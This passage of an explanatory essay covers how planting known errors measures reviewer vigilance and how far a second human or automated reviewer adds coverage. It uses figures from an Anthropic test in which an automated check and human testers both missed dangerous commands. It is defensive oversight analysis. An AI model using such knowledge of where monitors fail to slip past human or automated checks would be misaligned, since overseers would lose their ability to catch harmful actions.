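Planting errors probably makes reviewers more vigilant as well. If 1 real item in 1,000 is wrong, planting an error in 1 of every 100 makes errors about 11 times as common, so careful checking finds an error more often. Airport security does this with software that adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. The life-support experiments offer some evidence for this effect, since students who had experienced missed faults in training were far better at catching the next one. Telling reviewers what they missed also gives them feedback that ordinary work seldom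 provides.

The measured rate applies only while the organisation keeps planting errors. If it tests reviewers for a month and then stops, it may overestimate how well they do afterwards. Planting errors very rarely would disturb the work less, but at one planted error in every 500 items, a reviewer who handles 50 items a day would take 200 working days to see 20 planted errors. Pooling results from several reviewers is faster but hides differences between them.

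The larger problem is that planted errors may not resemble real ones. Somebody has to think of them, so they leave out the unforeseen failures that make an aid brittle. They may also be too obvious: Anthropic's testers faced a clearly dangerous command, but a harmful script can have an ordinary name. Reviewers may also learn to recognise the style of planted errors and catch those without getting better at catching others. Reusing real errors that once got past review avoids some of these problems, but still leaves out errors that nobody found.

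### What a second reviewer adds

If two reviewers each catch 70 per cent of errors and miss them independently, together they catch 91 per cent, because both miss only 0.3 × 0.3 = 9 per cent. In practice, an error that is hard for one person to see is usually hard for another. Suppose half of the errors are easy and half are hard, and each reviewer catches 95 per cent of the easy ones and 45 per cent of the hard ones. Each still catches 70 per cent overall, but together they catch about 85 per cent instead of 91, even if neither knows what the other decided.

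Two reviewers are likely to do worse if the second sees that the first has approved, or expects a colleague to catch whatever they miss. In Skitka's study, pairs working side by side did no better than individuals. The AI Act's requirement that two people confirm a match separately guards against copying, but the same poor photograph may still mislead both.

Errors also overlap when one of the checkers is a machine. In Anthropic's test, the automated check missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. If the testers had stopped those at the same rate as the rest, they would have stopped about 16. They stopped 6, so requiring both approvals would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0 to only 89.6 per cent.

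Shi and colleagues found a similar overlap. Their groups of three answered 62.5 per cent of all questions correctly, but only 36.7 per cent of those the model got wrong. Groups who could see possible answers from the AI got only 20.6 per cent of those questions right, although this comparison was not randomized. A second AI model would have been a less independent check than people were, because the correlation between two models' errors was 0.60, compared with 0.41 between a model's errors and the people's. An organisation that uses two checks should therefore plant errors in the whole process and count how many get past both. Multiplying the two miss rates will make the process look safer than it is.
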